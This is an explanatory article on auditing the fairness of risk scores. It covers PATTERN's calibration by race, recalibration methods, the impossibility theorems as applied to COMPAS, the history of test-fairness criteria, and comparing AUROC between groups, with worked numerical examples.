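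US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to help decide how quickly prisoners can earn early release. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who stay in the lower two of four risk levels can earn 15. The First Step Act, the 2018 law under which the tool was developed, requires the Justice Department to check it every year for racial and ethnic neutrality.

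As of January 2026, the newest check of PATTERN posted on the Federal Bureau of Prisons website was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). A January 2026 report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, still describes the version that this review tested.

The reviewers followed 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and ran the regression described above, with white people as the comparison group. The table shows how many percentage points each group's three-year rate differs from that of white people of the same sex with the same score. Differences in brackets are not statistically significant.

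| | Any rearrest or return to prison, men | Any rearrest or return to prison, women | Violent rearrest, men | Violent rearrest, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | (+0.9) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | (+1.4) | (+2.2) |
| Asian | −9.3 | (−9.9) | (−2.1) | (−3.3) |

A minus sign means the tool overestimates the group's risk relative to white people. For black men, the general score is too high and the violence score is too low, so no single correction would fix both. For Native American men, the general score is much too low. Among those it placed in the lower two risk levels, 53% were rearrested or returned to prison, compared with 26% of white men in those levels. The interaction terms were mostly close to zero, so the gaps in log odds do not change much from low scores to high ones. The gap for Asian women is one of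 the largest in the table, but there were only 96 of them, so it could be due to chance.

If arrest records overstate minor offending by black people and understate their violent offending, as the earlier evidence suggests, both gaps for black men are larger than the table shows. The Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 to track reconvictions instead of arrests. This could help with minor offences, but reconvictions also miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

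The general tool's overestimate of black women's risk rose from 6.9 points in the previous year's group to 7.9 points in this one. In 2022 the Justice Department moved the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial differences in who is placed in each level but did not change what a score means.

In November 2025, three of the tool's reviewers presented an attempted remedy in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025). They penalised the model for miscalibration within groups while fitting it. Calibration improved, but predictions got worse. They reported that, in the extreme, the model gives everyone the baseline rearrest rate. A model that did exactly this would not be calibrated within groups, because 28% of Asian men and 72% of Native American men in the 2019 group were rearrested or returned to prison.

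The trade-off exists because race is not an input to PATTERN. If the tool converted points to risk separately for each race, it could be calibrated for every group without discarding any information. PATTERN already does this for sex, with one points table for men and another for women. Doing it for race would mean openly treating a Native American prisoner as a higher risk than a white prisoner with the same record, which would probably face a constitutional challenge.

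### Recalibrating for everyone can leave groups further apart

When scores are too high or too low overall, developers usually correct them with a function fitted on new data. A common method, Platt scaling, uses a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's output. It applies the same correction to everyone, so it can't remove differences in calibration between groups.

*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from Ontario, where a model predicts which hospital patients aged 65 or over will remain in a bed after they no longer need one. The raw scores were far too high, with a calibration intercept of −2.26, probably because the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of delayed and other patients, when only 9% of real admissions involved a delay. Training on such a sample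 would inflate the log odds by about 2.3.

Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.14. But it widened the relative gaps in error between groups, particularly between women and men and between patients in areas with unstable housing and other patients. The researchers then fitted separate corrections by group. Splitting patients by housing instability worked best and brought the ratio of women's error to men's to 0.98. Errors for rural patients and for patients in areas with unstable housing were still 21% to 36% higher than in the comparison groups. Splitting by sex nearly equalised the errors of women and men but did less to close the gap by housing instability.

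These figures are ratios, so they can get worse without anyone being worse off. If the error falls from 0.33 to 0.14 in one group and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the other, the ratio worsens from 1.1 to 1.4 even though the scores are much more accurate for both groups. An auditor should report each group's error as well as the ratio.

The size of the remaining error is also puzzling. For a simpler model in the same study, Platt scaling produced an almost perfect intercept of 0.01 and slope of 1.01, but the reported calibration error was 14 points. Perhaps the measure heavily weights the few patients with high scores. This contradiction is a good reason to publish the plot along with the summary numbers.

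Calibration can also worsen over time, which a single check at launch would not detect. Ghazalbash and colleagues retrained the simpler model on patients first admitted before 2014 and tested it on those first admitted from 2015 onwards. Its intercept after Platt scaling was 1.02, so at a score of 0.5 the later patients' odds of a delay were almost three times what the model predicted.

### Why ordinary training often gets close

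Despite these failures, many models are roughly calibrated within groups even though their developers didn't aim for this. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt explained why in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. If the model overestimates the risk for women who receive a certain score, lowering their scores would reduce the error, so training pushes those scores down, provided the model can tell women from men using its inputs.

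They turned this into a bound by comparing a model with the best possible predictor, which outputs a person's true risk given all the inputs and their group. The model's *excess error* is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds the best predictor's. This equals the average squared distance between the two predictions, so the model's average miscalibration within groups is at most the square root of the excess error.

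For a group that makes up a share q of the population, the limit on average miscalibration is √(excess error / q). With an excess error of 0.0004, the limit is 2 points for the whole population but 20 points for a group that makes up 1% of it. A model with low excess error overall can therefore still be badly miscalibrated for a small minority.

The guarantee also weakens when the inputs don't reveal the group. Suppose 500 people in A and 250 in B have the same inputs, but their true risks are 60% and 30%. The model must give all 750 the same score, and the best one is 0.5 because 375 of them have the outcome. This underestimates the risk in A by 10 points and overestimates it in B by 20. More data and Platt scaling won't help, because any score that replaces 0.5 will also be the same for both groups. Fixing the problem requires adding group membership or another input that accounts for the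 difference.

The other inputs often already contain most of this information. A flexible model that uses addresses and detailed medical histories may predict someone's group well enough without having group as an input. A short points table like PATTERN's uses much less information.

### The dispute over race in clinical tools

Doctors have used group membership as an input for decades and are now abandoning much of that practice. The best-known case is the formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. For years it adjusted the result upwards for black patients, so their kidneys looked healthier than those of other patients with the same test result. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the adjustment delayed black patients' access to transplants.

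Hospitals in the Philadelphia area have dropped race from their kidney formula, a lung test, guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy and a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 patients received a kidney in 2023 because of the change to the kidney formula. Because donated kidneys are scarce, this figure shows that the formula affected who got one, but it doesn't show which formula measures kidney function more accurately. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools by November 2026.

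Opponents of race adjustments object to treating race as a biological variable. The California Health Care Foundation argues that race-adjusted tools delay diagnosis and restrict treatment. It says they remain in use because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for them, and none can easily remove them alone. Another concern is that the predictions could be self-fulfilling. The old childbirth calculator predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth for black and Hispanic women, which could steer more of them towards surgery.

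Defenders of race adjustments reply that removing race could make tools less precise and harm the patients the change was meant to help. In the example of the 750 people, the model that doesn't use group membership gives everyone a risk of 50%. A hospital that offers preventive treatment only to people with a risk of at least 55% would then treat nobody, although the 500 people in A have a true risk of 60%. The Digital Medicine Society, which favours removal, answers that doctors should replace race with the specific clinical and social factors that matter. That is the better solution where someone has measured those factors, but often nobody has.

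How much a calibration error matters depends on the decision. Doctors usually set a treatment threshold at the risk where the expected benefits just outweigh the harms. If that threshold is 20%, wrongly treating someone whose risk is 18% does little damage, because the benefits and harms nearly cancel out. Small calibration errors from leaving out race may therefore harm patients very little. This reasoning fails when the errors are large, or when patients compete for something scarce, such as a kidney.

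Including race may improve calibration in one tool and add nothing in another, so the question has to be settled separately for each tool. A hospital can check a tool by plotting its calibration for each racial group with and without race in the formula, using an outcome the hospital trusts. It therefore has to keep recording patients' race even after the formula stops using it.

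## Compare error rates, and why they conflict with calibration

To compare error rates, an auditor groups people by their actual outcome and checks the scores or decisions they received. In the worked example, groups A and B differ by more than chance would explain on both rates. The false positive rate is 33.3% in A and 14.3% in B, a gap of 19 points with a margin of error of about 5. The true positive rate is 75% in A and 50% in B, a gap of 25 points with a margin of error of about 7.

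An auditor can run a similar check before anyone chooses a threshold, by comparing groups' average scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines two versions of this check. A score has "balance for the positive class" if people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and "balance for the negative class" if the same is true of people without the outcome. Separation guarantees both, since it requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups among people with the same outcome.

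| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | (300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.50 | (150 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.2) / 300 = 0.40 |
| People without the outcome | (200 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.2) / 600 = 0.33 | (100 × 0.6 + 600 × 0.2) / 700 = 0.26 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet people in A score higher on average than people in B who had the same outcome, and a better-designed score could not have avoided this.

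### Why a calibrated score cannot balance both averages

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses simple algebra. Calibration means that among people with a score of s, a share s has the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The scores in a whole group therefore add up to the number of its members with the outcome. In group A, that number is 500 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2 = 400. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, p.

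The average score is also a weighted average of m1, the average among people with the outcome, and m0, the average among people without it:

p = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

Now suppose m1 and m0 are the same in both groups. The base rates are 0.4 and 0.3, so:

- 0.4 = 0.4 × m1 + 0.6 × m0
- 0.3 = 0.3 × m1 + 0.7 × m0

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.1 = 0.1 × (m1 − m0), so m1 − m0 = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m1 must be 1 and m0 must be 0. Everyone with the outcome therefore scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

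If an ordinary score had the same averages in B as in A for people with and without the outcome, the average score in B would be 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.38. Only 30% of B has the outcome, so the scores would be about 8 percentage points too high on average.

The conflict has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and no longer force m1 − m0 to be 1. A score can then pass all the tests, but might not. If B also had a base rate of 40% and everyone in it got a score of 0.4, the scores would be calibrated in both groups, but the average score among people with the outcome would be 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B.

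More data wouldn't resolve the conflict, since Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever designs the score already knows the exact risk for every combination of inputs. Adding group membership as an input wouldn't resolve it either. The theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk without software.

The proof doesn't require full calibration, only that the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) rederives a version by Stewart and colleagues in which the average scores may differ from the base rates, provided the difference is the same in both groups, because it then cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

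Matsui Smola and Smola also cover scores that satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated, such as ranks from 1 to 10. An auditor can produce a calibrated score by replacing each rank with the share of people at that rank who had the outcome. If the ranks satisfy separation, the new score does too, so it must predict the outcome perfectly. Northpointe therefore could not have avoided the conflict by pointing out that its scores were never meant as probabilities.

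### The same conflict in yes/no decisions

Chouldechova proved the conflict for decisions, using an equation that links the base rate to the other rates. In a group of N people:

- the number of true positives is N × p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate
- the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate
- there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive, where PPV is the positive predictive value

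Setting N × (1 − p) × FPR equal to N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV and rearranging gives:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

This matches the worked example:

- Group A: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 33.3%
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.50 = 14.3%

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to p / (1 − p), the odds of the outcome in each group. Suppose a rule had a PPV of 60% and found 75% of the people with the outcome in each group. The false positive rate would be 33.3% in A and 21.4% in B. If the false positive rate had to be 14.3% in both groups instead, a rule with the same PPV would find 32% of the people with the outcome in A and 50% in B.

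The equation also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS the base rates account for. Black defendants who were not rearrested were 1.91 times as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk label. That ratio is the product of three others:

- 1.63 for the odds of rearrest
- 1.38 for the true positive rates (72% against 52%)
- 0.85 for the predictive values, because flags on black defendants were correct slightly more often

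If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each race, and its flags had been correct equally often, only the first factor would remain and the ratio would have been about 1.6. So Northpointe was right that different base rates make some gap unavoidable, but those base rates did not require one this large.

The version for decisions has a loophole. A rule that flags only people who are certain to have the outcome has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. It can also flag the same share of people with the outcome in each group, say 10%. It is an imperfect predictor, since it misses the other 90%. But the outcome is more common among the unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate, so the rule fails the full version of predictive parity.

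The theorem rules out equal error rates only for decisions that keep predictive parity. Decisions based on calibrated scores can still have equal error rates if the decision rule gives up predictive parity. Whether unequal error rates harm anyone is a separate question.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, illustrate the choice with a medical test that is much better than COMPAS. In a group with a base rate of 20%, the test finds 80% of the people with the condition and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The question is how it should perform in a group with a base rate of 30%.

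| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 30%, same error rates | Base rate 30%, same predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | about 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | about 39% |
| Have the condition, if flagged | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Have the condition, if not flagged | 6% | 10% | 6% |

If a test has the same error rates across groups, what a result means for a patient depends on their group. Giving results the same meaning across groups nearly doubles the share of healthy people who get a false alarm.

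### How large a gap calibration forces

Real systems rarely need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even a score that nearly passes all their tests must come from a situation close to one of the two exceptions, but their theorem doesn't give a simple figure for how close.

Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact equation. For calibrated scores, let d1 be the gap between A and B in the average score of people with the outcome, and d0 the gap among people without it. With m1 and m0 measured in A:

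(base rate in A − base rate in B) × (1 − (m1 − m0)) = (base rate in B) × d1 + (1 − base rate in B) × d0

In the worked example, the left side is 0.1 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.083, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.076 = 0.083. A designer can move some of the gap from people with the outcome to people without it, or the reverse, but the weighted average of the two gaps stays at 8.3 points unless the score gets better at telling these people apart.

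The forced gap in average scores is therefore no larger than the gap in base rates, provided people with the outcome score at least as high on average as people without it. But the gaps in decisions can be much wider. In the worked example, a threshold turns every 0.6 into a yes and every 0.2 into a no, so a difference of 0.4 becomes a difference of 1. This multiplies the gaps by 2.5, from 10 and 7.6 points to 25 and 19.

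The equation also shows how good a calibrated score must be to keep both gaps in average scores within 5 points. Matsui Smola and Smola report the base-rate gaps below for three datasets common in fairness research.

| Dataset and groups | Gap in base rates | Smallest m1 − m0 that keeps both gaps within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, men and women | 19.9 points | 0.75 |
| COMPAS, black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.62 |
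| California incomes, white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 0.42 |

For COMPAS, m1 − m0 is far below 0.62. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 63% of the black defendants labeled higher-risk and 35% of those who were not. Using these two rates as scores gives a difference of about 0.08. Using all ten ranks instead of two labels would raise it somewhat.

### Evidence that near-equality is often possible

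Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept small differences, so the theorems discourage people from attempting what is feasible. They looked for decisions with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, and treated a margin of 5 percentage points as reasonable in many settings.

They began with combinations of rates that arithmetic allows. When overall accuracy replaces predictive value, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that work is 4r − 4r², where r is the tolerance divided by the gap in base rates and is at most one half. With a 10-point gap in base rates, a tolerance of 1 point leaves 36% of the pairs, and a tolerance of 5 points leaves all of them.

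For predictive values they had to count solutions by computer. The number rose from 3,640 to 199,314 as the tolerance went from zero to 10 points. There were more solutions for base rates of 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%, although both pairs are 10 points apart. Chouldechova's equation may explain why, since the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

They then tested five real datasets covering exam results in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census records. For each outcome and group characteristic, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to flag that would nearly equalise all three measures without lowering the predictive value. It found such a set for at least one list size in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three failures involved a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students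 and 9% for urban ones.

The program had access to everyone's outcome when it chose whom to flag. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, a model that selects them also exists, because a model could memorise the list. But a model that has to predict outcomes from inputs may not be able to find such a set, a problem they leave open.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easier to meet when a rule flags few people. In the diabetes data, the base rate was 90% for women and 45% for men, and the program succeeded only when it flagged 5% to 10% of patients. If a rule flags 5% of patients and 70% of those flagged have diabetes, it flags about 6% of the patients with diabetes and 4% of the others, which leaves little room for a large gap between women and men.

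In the worked example, making error rates nearly equal can mean treating people with the same score differently depending on their group. Suppose the rule flags 320 of the 500 people in A who score 0.6, chosen at random. In B, it flags all 250 people who score 0.6 and 25 of those who score 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 60.0% | 56.4% | 3.6 points |
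| True positive rate | 48.0% | 51.7% | 3.7 points |
| False positive rate | 21.3% | 17.1% | 4.2 points |
| Outcome rate among people not flagged | 30.6% | 20.0% | 10.6 points |

The three measures in Bell and colleagues' test are all within 5 points. But the rule now finds 347 people with the outcome instead of 450, and it passes over 180 people in A while flagging 25 people in B whose risk is a third as high. The last row, which the test leaves out, shows that being passed over now means something quite different in each group.

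*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, cites Bell and colleagues as evidence that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. It says they used 18 datasets, but they used five. More importantly, their experiment shows that a compromise is often mathematically possible, but it doesn't measure what a working model would lose under one. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues examined that loss for pretrial release in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Using the Broward County data, they found that the trade-off between public safety and common fairness criteria can be large.

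### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

A designer who insists on calibration might settle for equalizing just one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when this is possible. They measure errors using the scores themselves. The average score of people without the outcome, m0, is the "generalized false positive rate", and 1 − m1 is the "generalized false negative rate".

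For calibrated scores, these two errors have a fixed ratio:

(1 − m1) / m0 = (1 − p) / p

The ratio is 1.5 in A and 2.33 in B. On a graph with one error on each axis, all calibrated scores for A lie on one line, and all those for B lie on a steeper one. The lines meet only where both errors are zero, which proves the impossibility theorem again. But calibrated scores for A and B can often match on one of the two errors.

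Developers presumably can't improve the scores of the group with the larger error, or they would already have done so. The only option left is to make the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing some members of that group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random selection from a group has the group's base rate on average. The share of people whose scores must be replaced is:

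(error in the worse group − error in the better group) / (error if everyone in the better group got its base rate − error in the better group)

In the worked example, this produces some strange results.

| What the designer wants to equalise | Whose scores get worse | Share of scores replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with the outcome | A | (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 100% |
| Average score of people without the outcome | B | Impossible |
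| Sum of the two errors | A | (0.857 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833) = 14% |

To equalise the average score of people with the outcome, the designer must give everyone in A a score of 0.4, which discards all the information about them. To equalise it among people without the outcome, the average in B must rise from 0.26 to 0.33, but giving everyone in B the base rate raises it only to 0.30. Equalising the sum of the errors discards less information, but it slightly widens the gap between the groups among people without the outcome.

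Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** They predicted whether people earned over $50,000 and equalised the generalized false negative rates of women and men. This was feasible, but it widened the gap in false positives and increased errors overall.
- **Heart disease.** Their data covered 906 adults, split into middle-aged people and seniors. They equalised a weighted cost in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The costs were nearly equal to begin with, so the method changed little. This was the only experiment in which they considered it a viable option.
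- **COMPAS.** They tried to equalise the generalized false positive rates of black and white defendants, and it was impossible. Even giving every white defendant the white base rate would not have raised their error enough to match.

Telling a court to ignore what it knows about some randomly chosen defendants is hard to defend. The procedure makes one group's predictions worse without improving anyone else's, and treats similar people within that group differently. A less random method could spread the burden more evenly, but Pleiss and colleagues show that no calibrated method can meet the same constraint with fewer errors, given the scores available. A calibrated method also cannot equalise a second kind of error cost unless its predictions are perfect.

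They conclude that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than attempting a compromise. For COMPAS, they recommend collecting more data or finding better inputs for the group with the larger errors. This reduces the gap by improving that group's predictions rather than by withholding information.

### Test researchers found the same conflict in 1971

Psychologists studying school and job tests proved a similar theorem 45 years before the COMPAS dispute. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how this happened. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, which raised the question of whether their admission and hiring tests were legal.

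T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed a definition close to sufficiency. She called a test biased if a single formula for predicting later success from test scores gave results consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias against black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

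Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. The worked example also fails this criterion, since the ratio is 500/400 = 1.25 in A and 250/300 = 0.83 in B.

In the same year, Richard Darlington restated the rival definitions as correlations. Suppose the correlation between group and success is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and success is 0.5. The definitions then disagree about how strongly group and test score may be correlated:

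- Cleary's definition requires 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4
- Thorndike's requires 0.2
- a definition resembling separation, under which group has no link to the score among equally successful people, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

All three agree if the test predicts success perfectly or if group and success are uncorrelated, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the formulas for Cleary's definition and the one that resembles separation probably hold only if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, an assumption Darlington did not mention.

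Other researchers soon described most of the modern criteria. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalized odds and predictive parity. Their paper appeared in a journal issue devoted to fair selection, after which this line of research almost stopped.

The researchers had found that they could not use mathematics to choose between the definitions. Linn wrote that each definition contained hidden values that people should discuss openly. Petersen and Novick thought selectors should stop comparing groups on such measures and instead weigh the benefits and harms of each decision, counting greater equality of opportunity as a benefit. Cole wrote in 2001 that the results of this work had been "ultimately disappointing", because nobody had produced an agreed method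 for deciding whether a test was fair.

### No finite checklist can certify fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor cannot settle the matter with any finite list of tests.

Suppose an auditor looks at 100 people without the outcome in each of two groups, A and B, and 30 in each group score above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a false positive rate of 30%. But all 30 in A might score above 0.7, and none in B, so a threshold of 0.7 would give rates of 30% and 0%. The auditor can add a check at 0.7, but the rates could still differ at 0.6 or 0.8.

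The general proof represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each fairness criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction, and the groups pass if that length is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so two groups can pass every criterion on the list and still differ in a direction it doesn't cover. Unlike the older theorems, this result holds even when the base rates are equal.

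Only a complete set of checks can rule out every difference between groups. For error rates, this means comparing the groups at every possible threshold, which amounts to requiring separation. For the meaning of scores, it amounts to requiring sufficiency. When base rates differ, only a perfect score satisfies both requirements, so adding more checks of each kind leads, in the limit, to the classical theorem.

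The same reasoning applies to a third criterion, independence, which requires scores to have the same distribution in each group as a whole. When base rates differ, a score cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency, because together they imply equal base rates. It can satisfy both independence and separation only if it contains no information about the outcome.

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate how fast the conflict tightens. If a calibrated score passes the best m checks for separation in each outcome class, the average distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0) is at most:

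1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates)

This limit is weak in practice. For a calibrated score, the average distance is at most 0.5, so with the 13.2-point gap in the COMPAS data, the formula rules out nothing until m reaches about 230.

The theorem also assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. COMPAS scores take only ten, so an auditor who compares error rates at all nine possible cutoffs has checked separation completely. For richer data, a few checks can still detect most of the difference between groups. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, the best two checks left about 10% of the squared difference between black and white defendants' data undetected. It took 12 checks to reach the same level for the Adult Income data and 30 for the California data.

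They call any remaining difference between the groups' data "residual unfairness", even if no decision depends on it. Two groups of loan applicants may differ in age, for instance, without the lender treating anyone badly. They accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application, and advise designers to choose criteria deliberately for the people a system affects.

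## Check how well the score ranks people in each group

When base rates differ, even a very accurate score will usually produce unequal error rates, so a gap in error rates is poor evidence that the score serves one group badly. But calibration is also poor evidence that a score serves a group well, because a score can be calibrated and contain almost no information. An auditor therefore needs to measure *discriminative ability*, which is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't. (The term has nothing to do with unfair discrimination.)

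The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As in the radiotherapy example, it is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores above a random person without it, with ties counting as half. Here, both people come from the same group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In group B of the worked example, half of the people with the outcome score 0.6, and 85.7% of the people without it score 0.2. If each person with the outcome is paired with each person without it, the person with the outcome has the higher score in 0.5 × 0.857 = 43% of pairs. Another 50% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68, compared with 0.71 in group A.

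### A useless score can be perfectly calibrated

Now replace every score in group B with 0.3, the group's base rate.

| | Group A | Group B, original scores | Group B, everyone scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| People flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| People flagged at a threshold of 0.25 | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and everyone flagged gets treatment. Under the original scores, 250 people in B get treatment, and 150 of them need it. Under the new scores, nobody in B gets treatment, while 500 people in A still do. The only people in B who benefit are the 100 who avoid treatment they didn't need.

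If a flag means jail, those 250 people in B go free, including 100 who would not have offended, while people in A with the same 60% risk are locked up. The other 150 go on to harm victims. Many of those victims may also belong to B, since most victims of violent crime know the offender, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out.

At a threshold of 0.25, the effect reverses. The original scores still flag 250 people in B, but the new ones flag all 1,000, so a court would jail 750 people whose risk is only 20%. Blurring a group's scores pulls them towards its base rate, which removes flags if the base rate is below the threshold and adds them if the base rate is above it.

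A lender could deliberately use calibrated scores to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that wants to turn away black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are more common. The bank scores people by zip code alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, since black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. Yet the bank can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant, including those with the income and credit history of good borrowers. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

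In the worked example, suppose the outcome is default and the bank refuses anyone with a risk of 25% or more. With the original scores, it lends to 750 people in B. If it instead scores everyone in B at 0.3, it lends to no one in B, but still lends to 500 people in A who have the same 20% risk as those 750.

The bank in this story gives up profit in order to discriminate, but a careless developer can cause the same harm unintentionally by leaving out an important input. Comparing AUROC between groups may not reveal this harm either. If the bank scores everyone by zip code, the AUROC could be equally low for black and white applicants. The auditor also needs to compare the bank's score with a model that uses everything the bank knows about its applicants.

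A score that has only passed a test of sufficiency could still rank people worse than chance. If a developer set each person's score to one minus their true risk, people with the same score would still have the same risk in both groups. But the people with the lowest risk would get the highest scores, and the AUROC would be 0.29 in A and 0.32 in B. If a score is calibrated within groups, its AUROC can't fall below 0.5 in either group, because higher scores always mean higher risk.

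### Equal calibration and equal ranking ability are compatible

Petersen and colleagues hold that the purpose of a risk score is to estimate people's true risk. They call a score's usefulness for this purpose its *epistemic value*, and consider the score fair if this value is similar for every group. They separate this from the fairness of decisions because developers may not know the decision threshold in advance, the threshold may change, and a doctor who reads the score may not follow a fixed rule.

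On this view, neither calibration nor good ranking is enough alone. A score could give 0.51 to everyone who will have the outcome and 0.49 to everyone else. It would rank people perfectly, but every prediction would be off by 49 percentage points. Petersen and colleagues therefore ask that a score be similarly calibrated in each group and rank people similarly well within each group.

The impossibility theorems don't rule out this combination, because equal AUROC is a much weaker requirement than separation. Suppose a third group has 500 people with a score of 0.4 and 500 with a score of 0.8, and the scores are calibrated. Its base rate is 60% and group A's is 40%, but both groups have an AUROC of 0.71.

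*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a model that predicts arrests for violent crime from the Broward County data. Its AUROC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. The higher rate therefore didn't mean that the model's information about black defendants was worse.

Less informative scores would have lowered the false positive rate for black defendants. The researchers blurred these defendants' scores by merging low-risk and high-risk people and assigning everyone in the merged group its average risk. With a detention threshold of 25%, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court using those scores would choose which black defendants to detain largely by chance, rather than detaining the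 most dangerous ones.

### A depression model that works better for some groups

Petersen and colleagues built a model from national health records to predict a diagnosis of major depression, using demographic information on more than 400,000 people. Its overall calibration error was less than one percentage point, but it ranked people better in some groups than in others, with AUROCs ranging from 0.6 to 0.75.

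How well the score ranks people within each group matters if a health service offers help to the people with the highest scores. When a model can't distinguish between the members of a group, it gives them scores close to the group's average, so few of them reach the top of the list. Petersen and colleagues found that people in groups with a higher AUROC tended to get more extreme scores, so a rule that started with the highest scores would select them sooner.

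Half of the people in the data had a diagnosis of depression, a far larger share than in the general population. The calibration result therefore would not hold for ordinary patients, whose scores would be much too high without recalibration.

Good ranking within each group doesn't guarantee that each group gets a proportionate share of the help. Petersen and colleagues consider a rule that a group's share of the people selected should match its share of the people with the outcome. In the worked example, B has 300 of the 700 people with the outcome (43%) but only 250 of the 750 people flagged (33%). The rule is the same as the test Thorndike proposed in 1971, except that it must hold at every threshold in use. Accurate scores generally fail it because risk is distributed differently in each group. Petersen and colleagues suggest that developers might report both an honest estimate of risk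 and a separate ranking for allocating places.

### Put a margin of error on each group's AUROC

To compare groups, an auditor calculates the AUROC for each one on people the developers didn't use for training. Petersen and colleagues calculate the margin of error by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the group's members, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the AUROC. They do this 200 times and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

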